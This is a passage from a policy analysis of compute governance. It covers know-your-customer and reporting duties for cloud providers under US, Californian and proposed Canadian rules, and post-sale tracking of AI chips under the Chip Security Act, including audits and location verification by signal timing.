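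The ownership test has gaps. If five partners hold 20% each, none reaches 25%, and the provider has to judge who is in control. Registries of company owners are also incomplete. Egan and Heim expected help from an American register that was due to open in January 2024, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it. Canada has required federally incorporated companies to file similar information since January 2024, while provincially incorporated companies follow their province's rules.

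These checks can establish that a company exists, that its directors are real people and that none of them is on a sanctions list. They are much less likely to reveal that the company is acting for somebody else. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest adopting banks' practice of enhanced due diligence, which can include paying for an investigator's report on the owners. Customers that resell compute need separate treatment, because a provider that knows the reseller well may still know nothing about the people using the chips.

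### Asking the purpose and measuring the use

The provider would also ask the customer for a general description of the project. It can't verify most of the answer, since it does not normally read customers' code or data, but asking still has some value. If the statute makes a false answer an offence, an investigator who later learns the truth can bring a simple case. Some false answers will also conflict with information the provider already collects for billing and maintenance.

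| Data the provider holds | What the provider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and IP addresses | Who claims to be the customer, and who pays | Whether someone else directs the customer |
| Billing records | Which chips the customer rented and for how long, and so the most operations it could have performed | Whether it ran one job or a thousand |
| Network traffic and power use | Which machines worked together, how hard, and how much data they exchanged with the internet | What the model can do and what data it learned from |

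Heim and colleagues note that customers can hardly alter their bills but can disguise network patterns by changing how a job runs, though this would probably slow the job. Billing records are therefore the best basis for a threshold.

Egan and Heim propose warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose a statute set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations a year and counted every rented chip as running at full speed. That is about 2.8 million hours of use on an H100 chip. A customer renting 10,000 H100s would use 240,000 chip-hours a day. It would get the first warning on the sixth day and the second on the tenth, and cross the threshold on the twelfth. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would not have performed 10²⁵ operations until the 29th day. Counting chips at full speed therefore starts the duty early, but it lets the provider and the customer check the figure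 against an invoice.

The provider should measure the customer's total use rather than estimate the size of a particular model. Egan and Heim note that experiments and corrections can raise a project's compute to between two and four times that of the training run. Heim and colleagues would have providers also record the rate of use. A customer that moved a half-finished training job from one provider to another could stay below the reporting threshold for total use at each, but both providers would see an unusually large cluster running.

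Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because in 2023 most customers used either far less compute than the threshold or far more. A low threshold would create more of them. For example, the university consortium with 800 chips would come close to 10²⁵ operations every year, and its provider would warn it each time.

### Keeping records and reporting

A model may cause harm long after its training, so providers have to keep records for years. If a developer trains a model in 2027 and someone misuses it in 2031, a rule that requires keeping records for only two years may leave investigators with none. Canada's anti-money-laundering rules generally require businesses to keep records for five years. Each record can be short, listing the customer, its owners, the stated purpose, the type and number of chips, and the dates.

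Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the government would define high-risk profiles, and providers would report the customers who matched them. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having unexplained funding, and requesting much more compute than the leading models need. Several others concern ties to particular countries, such as a director's affiliation with a research institution there. A provider that applied these loosely could treat nationality as evidence. Heim and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that providers would report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

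The law could instead require providers to report every customer above the threshold. The regulator would receive more names, but providers wouldn't have to judge customers' intentions from a few bills and traffic records. Automatic reports are also better for checking against a registry of developers, because a developer that has failed to register may not look suspicious to its cloud provider.

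### How far the comparison with banks holds

In Canada, a bank that receives $10,000 or more in cash must report it to FINTRAC, the federal financial intelligence agency. Under the *24-hour rule*, the bank must add up smaller amounts received within 24 hours if it knows they come from the same person or are for the same beneficiary, and report them when the total reaches $10,000. The rule responds to *structuring*, in which people split a large sum to stay below the reporting threshold. American banks have a similar daily threshold. Egan and Heim expect some compute customers to try structuring too.

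A compute rule can add up a customer's uses as the bank rule adds up cash transactions, but it needs a window of months rather than a day. In 24 hours, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ with a daily window would apply only to clusters nearly 30 times that size or larger. A rolling year would be preferable, so that a customer's total does not reset each January. Each bank adds up only its own customers' cash, so a rule copied from banking would also miss a customer who divides a job among several providers.

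Egan and Heim draw a lesson about enforcement from American bank reporting. Regulators did not enforce the reporting law between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, though customers also became more evasive. Enforcement needs staff as well as penalties. The 2024 US budget provided $229 million for FinCEN, the American counterpart of FINTRAC, including funding for 350 employees.

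The biggest weakness in the comparison with banks is that cloud providers see less of the relevant information. A bank sees a payment's amount, sender and recipient, which is most of what an investigator wants to know about it. A cloud provider sees how long the chips ran, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Money laundering is also a crime, whereas training a large model is usually lawful, so nearly all the reports would be about people doing nothing wrong. A cloud provider is also more likely than a bank to compete with the customers it monitors.

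Banks also have international support that cloud companies lack. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Egan and Heim want an equivalent for compute. Heim and colleagues expect this to be harder to arrange, because governments may agree less about AI than about organised crime, and some may use lax rules to attract data centres.

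Banks' compliance costs probably overstate what customer checks would cost cloud providers. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, but they have to check almost everyone who opens an account. A scheme limited to the customers who use the most computing power would involve far fewer checks.

### The American rule on foreign customers

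The Commerce Department proposed the most detailed version in January 2024, and its text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). It would have required every American company that rents out computing infrastructure to verify its foreign customers and their beneficial owners, using the same 25% test, before opening an account. The proposal set no minimum size and covered free trials. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account, and make their foreign resellers run the same checks.

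The rule was aimed at foreign customers, but it would also have affected Americans, because providers would have had to find out whether each new customer was American and use reasonable diligence to check those who said they were. Once a provider had confirmed that a customer and all its owners were American, the rule would no longer have applied to that customer.

A separate clause on AI would have given providers 15 days to report a foreign customer's transaction that they knew could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

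The proposal's older aim was to catch hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to new ones. Its second aim was to close a gap in export controls. According to GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars*, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, argued that since the government restricted chip exports, it also had to consider foreign use of the same chips in American data centres.

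Some companies and groups that commented on an earlier outline in 2021 supported broad record-keeping, while others thought skilled attackers would get around any identity check. Commenters also raised concerns about cost, possible conflicts with European and Californian privacy law, and lost foreign business. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told GZERO Media that the measures would delay China by a few years but that it would eventually find a way around them.

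Allison and Triolo (2024) wrote in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that final rules were due before the end of that year, but none followed. The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the AI reports were based on President Biden's 2023 order. The AI reports lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### California's clause on computing clusters

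California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), was mainly about developers, but section 22604 would have required companies that operate computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer, American or foreign, who used enough compute to train a "covered model". A covered model was generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

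The operator would have had to

- obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these steps before each further use of that size;
- keep the IP addresses and times of access;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request; and
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

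An operator that broke these rules risked a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. Penalties for related violations were capped at $10 million, only a tenth of the cost of a $100 million training run.

The clause was weak as a reporting duty. It did not require the operator to find out who owned the customer, and the operator sent nothing to the state unless the Attorney General asked, so an official would already have needed a reason to look. The timing was also awkward, because the duty began when a customer used enough compute, according to the digest published by CalMatters, but the operator had to assess what a "prospective customer" intended.

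The main argument for covering domestic customers, from Heim and colleagues, was that a dangerous model could just as easily come from a developer at home. Privacy advocates objected to making operators collect personal information. The bill partly addressed this objection by letting corporate customers give company contact details instead of an individual's, but that would also have made it harder to find the people behind a shell company.

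Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, he criticised the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models but did not single out the cluster clause. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require cluster operators to identify customers. California therefore relies on developers' own reports and has no records from cluster operators to check them against.

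### Later bills in Congress

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It followed an April 2024 framework under which companies selling or renting large amounts of AI hardware would vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and report large purchases or uses. The bill applied this approach to sellers of advanced chips and owners of very large data centres. It lapsed when the session of Congress ended about two weeks after its introduction.

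In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer revived the checks on foreign customers in a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). Providers would verify all foreign customers and tell the intelligence agencies about any linked to a "specified foreign entity", a category that includes Chinese military companies. The bill's title refers to training AI models, but its duties don't mention training or set a threshold, so a foreigner renting a small web server would face the same check as a frontier developer.

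In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would allow providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said companies needed legal clarity to do this. A voluntary rule would help providers that suspect misuse but worry that reporting it would break the law, though it would not affect those that choose not to look for misuse.

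| Proposal | Customers covered | Use that triggers the checks | Owners | Records | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | All | About the compute used for GPT-4 | Yes | Yes, no set period | Customers matching high-risk profiles |
| Commerce Department rule, 2024 | Foreign | Any | Yes | Two years after last use | Large training runs, within 15 days |
| SB 1047, 2024 | All | Enough to train a covered model | No | Seven years | On request |
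| Gottheimer bill, January 2026 | Foreign | Any | Not specified | Not specified | Customers linked to specified foreign entities |

California's approach of covering large customers from any country suits an AI safety law better than checking every foreign customer. A drafter could add the ownership test and the 15-day deadline from the Commerce Department's rule.

The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that people use over the internet. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that such a law can work only if providers check their customers effectively, because they cannot refuse a prohibited customer they have not identified.

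The Commerce Department issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres abroad that serve such companies must also identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). A data centre in Quebec with American chips may therefore have to check who owns some of its customers, even if Canada passes no law of its own.

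Microsoft wants Congress to go further and require American cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI on their services and report questionable behaviour. Its president, Brad Smith, was due to renew this call on 8 December 2026 (The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026)). Smith presents the checks as an extra safeguard for open models. Microsoft has supported the idea since 2023. It is the second-largest cloud company and could absorb the cost more easily than most competitors, so its support is weak evidence that the burden would be light for others.

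### Cost and false alarms

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It assumed that identifying and verifying a customer would take 20 minutes. Only about 9% of either total was for handling reports from resellers and reports on AI training. Most of the rest was for checking foreign customers and keeping the procedures current, so the estimated cost is mainly a reason not to check every customer.

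A threshold removes most of that work but not the fixed costs. The bureau expected a manager to need two weeks to write the procedures, or about $9,400 at the hourly rate it used. Any company that owns thousands of AI chips can afford this. Investigating the owners of a large foreign customer would cost more, but a provider could pass that cost on to the customer in the contract.

False alarms are a bigger problem if the law requires providers to work out what customers are doing. Heim and colleagues describe research in which software used technical records from the machines to sort jobs into ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, so the records were tidier than a commercial provider's would be.

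Even software that classifies jobs correctly 95% of the time may not be accurate enough. Suppose a provider handles 2,000 large jobs a year, ten of which are training runs that it should report. If its software is right 95% of the time about both training runs and other jobs, it would correctly flag nine or ten training runs and wrongly flag about 100 other jobs, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

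A false alarm can be expensive for a customer, who may lose access to the chips for a week during the investigation. Providers may also avoid customers who are hard to check, as banks have done under anti-money-laundering rules. A young company with foreign investors could then struggle to rent compute even though nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

Heim and colleagues would reduce the errors by looking only at very large jobs, asking customers to declare what they are running, and following up on uncertain cases before reporting them. The simpler solution is to have providers report chip-hours and let the regulator interpret them. A report that a company used three million chip-hours is either correct or incorrect, and it does not accuse the company of wrongdoing. The statute should also let the customer see and correct the report, except when disclosure would endanger an investigation.

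### Confidentiality and rival developers

These checks do not let the government see what customers store or run, as supporters point out in Issues in Science and Technology in response to fears of surveillance. But developers also keep other information secret, such as the size and dates of a training run, and a government database of it would attract spies.

The 2024 rule would have required too much by making providers report how a customer protected its model weights and any breaches the customer had suffered in the past four years. Providers often would not know, and the reports would have given a thief a list of weak targets. A legislature that needs this information should get it from the developer.

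Canada's Access to Information Act already protects some of what a provider would report. It requires federal institutions to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies supply, though it allows some disclosure in the public interest. An AI statute could also limit which officials see the reports and for what purpose. Demanding customer records without a warrant would raise a constitutional question as well as a commercial one.

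*Confidential computing* may eventually help. The chip keeps the customer's work encrypted so that the provider cannot read it, and the same hardware could let a customer prove a single fact about that work, such as having run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested such proofs in commercial use, so a statute should permit them but not depend on them.

A cloud provider that also builds AI already knows how many chips a rival rents from it, but may not know the rival's plans or investors. A duty to identify customers and report large uses could require the rival to disclose both to the provider. Separating the provider's compliance staff from its AI team would help, if someone audits the separation.

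A better arrangement would split the report in two. The customer would file its purpose and ownership directly with the regulator and receive a reference number. The provider would confirm the number and report only the chip-hours, and the regulator could then match the two reports. The provider would learn almost nothing new about its customers, but it would still notice if a large one had no number.

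Egan and Heim also want providers to share information, so that they can spot a customer who splits a project among several of them. Competitors who exchange customer lists may break competition law. Egan and Heim mention a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. If each provider reports to the regulator anyway, the regulator can compare the lists without the companies exchanging them.

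Conversely, a cloud company that has invested billions in a developer has a reason to overlook a missing report. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly limits on the partnerships themselves. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), which includes sample legislation, covers both customer identification and rules on moving data between clouds. Easier switching could also help when the provider and developer are rivals, because a developer that distrusts its provider could move to another.

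### Customers who move abroad

Customers who dislike the checks can rent compute in another country. Fortune (2024) reported that when the American rule came out, cloud companies worried about restrictions that allied countries did not share. Egan and Heim accept that a country acting alone could lose business to places with weaker rules. The country would also lose the ability to monitor the customers it most wanted to watch.

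An honest developer has fairly weak reasons to leave. It would spend a few hours on forms for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and large numbers of linked chips are hard to find anywhere. Confidentiality matters more than the paperwork, since a developer may well accept an identity check but refuse to let its plans reach a foreign government. The European Union's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, so requiring reports on European customers could also force a provider to break one country's law or another's.

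Heim and colleagues suggest the provider could report to the government of the country where the customer is based, if that government is an ally and agrees to share some of the information. Canada could offer such an agreement to the United States and the EU, but it would need to use a compatible threshold. Otherwise, a provider with customers in three countries would have to keep three different counts.

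Customers with something to hide have a stronger reason than others to leave, and a Canadian duty on its own would mostly send them elsewhere. It would still have some value, because they would lose access to Canadian data centres and have fewer alternatives. How many alternatives remain depends largely on the United States. Its November 2026 rule can apply to data centres in other countries because they use American chips, but it focuses on China and other embargoed countries. A developer from anywhere else could still rent chips in a country without such a duty.

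## Tracking chips after sale

A cloud provider can check only the customers of the machines it runs. If a reseller secretly moves a few thousand chips to another country, the people who install them there can avoid these checks. Some lawmakers therefore want duties that still apply after the hardware is first sold. They have proposed registers of sales, reports of missing chips, inspections and *location verification*, a check that a chip is in the place its seller reported or its licence specifies. The most comprehensive proposal is the US Chip Security Act. Its purpose is to keep chips out of China, so only some of its tools suit a law about how people use AI domestically.

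### The evidence on smuggling

In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them went on to China. At $300,000 or more for a server with eight GPUs, that sum would buy at most about 67,000 GPUs. Prosecutors also say the group set out thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to satisfy inspectors. These are allegations, but anyone designing an inspection should assume that someone will try this.

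Estimates of the total are rough because researchers have to work from court cases, news reports and resellers' advertisements. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Its middle estimate of 140,000 would be enough for fourteen clusters of the size in the earlier training example. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government tightened its controls. *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal for the Chip Security Act by the lobbying group FDD Action, cites reports of smuggled chips at DeepSeek.

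Nvidia long disputed this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. After this testimony it is hard to argue that smuggling doesn't happen, but nobody has a reliable figure for its scale.

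### Registers, reports and audits

A register of sales would list each chip's serial number and model, its seller and buyer, the delivery address and the date. When an owner resold the chip, both sides would file the transfer, so a regulator could notice a sale that only one of them had reported. Vehicle registration works similarly. But a front company can file all the required paperwork. In the Super Micro case, a register might have shown thousands of servers at the Southeast Asian company's address long after they had left.

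A duty to report diversion requires a seller to tell the government when it learns that a chip is somewhere it should not be. This adds little burden, but it has the same flaw as the stolen-data offence in AIDA, because a company that never checks has nothing to report. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is meant to address this by rewarding insiders. As introduced in April 2025, it would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects using their information. The Senate passed an amended version by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action.

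Audits are the most direct check, and sampling makes them less work than they sound. Suppose a data centre claims to hold 10,000 registered chips but has sold 500 of them. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 60 are present is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of discovering that chips are missing. If only 100 chips were missing, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. A small team could check either sample in a few days.

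The calculation assumes that the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake one. Someone who counts cabinets will count dummy servers too. Requiring each sampled chip to answer a cryptographic challenge is much safer, because an empty case cannot respond and a borrowed chip would return the wrong identity. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act provides only for "periodic" audits, which could allow a site to prepare. The objection is sound, since an operator with a month's warning might be able to bring some of the missing chips back for the day.

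### Timing a signal

Inspectors cannot visit every site, so engineers have proposed checking a chip's location over the network. Recent data centre GPUs each contain a unique secret cryptographic key. A *landmark* server, whose position the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

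Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way:

maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

The chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light in an optical fibre travels at only about 200,000 km per second, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign the number. But radio signals travel at almost the full speed of light, so a regulator should use the 1,500 km figure unless it is sure the signal travelled only through fibre.

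This method's usefulness depends on geography. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province, so if a chip responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is not in Hainan or mainland China. The chip could still be outside Singapore, since Bangkok is also within range. To rule out China, a landmark in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a response within about 0.9 milliseconds, and the chip might take longer than that to sign its response. Using landmarks in several cities can narrow down the chip's location, but it will always be difficult to tell which side of such a close border the chip is on.

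A successful check proves that a device holding the chip's key was inside the circle at that moment. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive early. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another device close to the landmark. A well-equipped laboratory might manage this for a few chips, but doing it for thousands would be expensive.

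A location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. Every chip in the Congressional Research Service's example of remote use through third countries could have passed. A chip that stops responding may be broken, unplugged, on a network that its owner has closed for security, or smuggled into China. A law that relies on location checks therefore has to specify how long a chip can go without responding before its owner must explain or let an inspector in.

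### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. It would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on every advanced AI chip before export, within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Companies with export licences would have had to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering.

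A House redraft dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the 180 days to a year, added a list of acceptable methods and introduced a clause on kill switches. Representative Bill Huizenga, who leads the House bill, offered a further revision in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out this timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

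- within 210 days, the Commerce Department reports to Congress on which methods it plans to use;
- within 270 days, it publishes proposed regulations;
- within a year, it issues a final rule, and exported chips must have a security mechanism;
- within two years, it assesses whether to strengthen the mechanisms, and it then has up to two more years to require any improvements.

The department could choose among four kinds of mechanism:

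- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another organisation the department considers reliable;
- timed signals to a landmark server;
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

A chip would therefore not necessarily report its own location. The department may set different rules by region and by company. Microsoft could probably satisfy the rule for its own data centre in Malaysia with a signed statement, while a little-known company nearby might have to run location checks.

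| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must show | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required of companies with export licences | Optional for the department to require |
| Who must supply data for a register | Companies with export licences | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip |
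| Stronger mechanisms later | Required if the department finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct the department to require them |

The 2026 text is weaker than the 2025 bill in most respects. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country the department names. If a Malaysian company secretly sold its chips to a Thai one, a licence holder who found out would have had to report it under the 2025 bill. The 2026 text might not require this, since Thailand is not under an embargo. The reporting rule itself became optional only recently. The March 2026 committee text that Rehman quotes says the final rule "includes" one, while the June text says it "may".

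The register is an exception. Both versions let the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, but the later one lets it demand information from far more companies. Drafters seem to have struggled with this part. An August 2025 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), contains the bracketed question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Legislators who create a register should define the required record in the statute.

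The June text also leaves open who has the main duty. It requires chips to have a mechanism and requires the department to consult on which "categories of persons" are responsible. But it excludes contract manufacturers such as TSMC, unless they also design the chip, and covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, so a gaming card would not count.

The Act provides that nothing in it may be construed to "direct" the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. A *kill switch* would let someone disable a chip remotely, and *geofencing* would stop it working outside a permitted area. The Act therefore doesn't order the department to impose a kill switch, but it doesn't clearly forbid the department to do so under another law, although people often describe the clause as a ban. A separate clause preserves the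 department's other enforcement powers. A legislature that wanted a ban would write that no official may require a remote means of disabling a chip, under this Act or any other.

The department could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and several other conditions were met. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The July 2025 redraft had required only seven days' notice.

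### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Accounts of the vote differ. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, in which no one records how each member voted, while *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gives a count of 42 to 0. Neither mentions any opposition. The official record, the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026), records only that the committee ordered the bill reported as amended.

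Supporters then turned to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress was almost certain to pass. By July they were moving to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to it. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defence bill ran into trouble for unrelated reasons, mainly the war in Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, the following week (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

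On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three chip measures. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the combined text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. The article links the measures' momentum to scrutiny of Huang's relationship with a former executive of the company Megaspeed, whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang disputes that the former executive is a Chinese asset.

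As of 8 December 2026, the tracking requirements were close to becoming law. Both chambers still had to pass the combined text, and the president had to sign it. If that happened before the end of the year and the final text kept the June deadlines, the main duty would begin by the end of 2027 and any stronger mechanisms by the end of 2030. If the trend Epoch AI describes continues, the industry would by then have sold several times as many chips as exist today.

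The defence bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in the same report. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed separately, has a similar aim. Location checks cannot control remote access, because the chip does not move.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's main public argument is about security. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a hidden way of disabling chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

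This is a strong argument against kill switches. If one command could disable Nvidia's chips everywhere, a thief who obtained it could shut down hospitals and banks at once. The argument is much weaker against a timed signal, since a landmark server only receives a signed number and has no control over the chip. Supporters can also point to the kill-switch clause. Still, a location check requires software that answers outside messages, which can have bugs. A cautious rule would let the owner run this software on a separate machine, publish the code, and allow independent researchers to test it.

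A second objection is that the technology is not ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is only his account. It fits with a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays. However, tracking is easier with willing customers than against smugglers, and "untested" seems a fair description of tracking smuggled chips.

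The commercial objection is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report to American-controlled servers and will buy from someone else. There is some evidence for this. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Supporters reply that tracking could increase sales, because a government that can check where chips are may allow larger shipments to more countries. The same argument appears in the opening section of the 2025 bill. But the June text provides only for recommendations on looser controls, so a company would accept the cost now for a benefit that may never come.

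Lost sales are probably a small risk for now, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply. They would matter more if Chinese manufacturers caught up. Nvidia's view of the trade-off deserves some scepticism, because the company earns as much from a chip that a buyer later smuggles as from any other.

### What an AI statute could borrow

An export official wants to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country or user, and has little interest in what it computes once it is lawfully in an approved place. A regulator applying an AI statute is concerned mainly with what the chip computes. If a developer in Montreal trains a dangerous model on chips it bought legally, the chips will pass every location check, but the regulator will still need to know about the training.

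The Chip Security Act reflects this difference. The June text does not direct the department to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. The 2025 bill came closer to the concerns of an AI statute in one respect, because it required the department to study "workload verification", or ways to check what a chip is being used for. Later versions dropped that study and another on ways to alter illegally acquired chips.

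A register of sales is the most useful tool to carry over. It would be used to count the computing power inside the country and identify its owners, rather than to find chips that have left the permitted area. It would give the government the hardware count that AIGS Canada wanted, and a second record for companies such as Google that report on their own use.

Audits can also be used domestically, where they are easier because inspectors can have a legal right of entry. Reports of diversion would become reports of theft, loss or unexplained transfer.

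Timed signals are poorly suited to AI regulation, especially in Canada. A landmark in Toronto would need to receive a reply within roughly 0.6 milliseconds to show that a chip was in Toronto and not in Buffalo, about 95 km away. Many Canadian data centres are close to the American border, so an inspector with a list of serial numbers would be more reliable. Who controls a chip also matters much more to an AI regulator than whether it has crossed into New York State, since preventing chips from leaving the country is a task for Canada's export rules.

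### Importers and resellers in Canada

Canada cannot supervise the foreign companies that make these chips, but every chip they send to a Canadian data centre has to cross the border, and somebody in Canada has to import it. A statute could therefore require

- importers to declare the model, number and serial numbers of data centre AI chips, including those inside servers;
- resellers to report any buyer whose purchases in a year, counted together with its affiliates', exceed a set amount of computing performance;
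- large owners to report transfers and disposals, and to admit inspectors;
- all of them to report theft or unexplained loss within a few days.

The import declaration would also cover the TPUs Google brings in for its own use. The declaration needs its own form because customs codes for computers generally do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. If a supplier such as Nvidia or Dell has the serial numbers, the importer can require them as a condition of purchase, which gives the rule some effect on foreign companies without Canada having to regulate them.

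The threshold for resellers could use the "total processing performance" measure from US export rules. A limit of 10 million a year per buyer equals about 630 H100s, or one Vera Rubin cabinet. It would exempt a student with a gaming computer and nearly every shop. If a university consortium bought 800 H100s within a year, it would appear in a report, which the seller would file.

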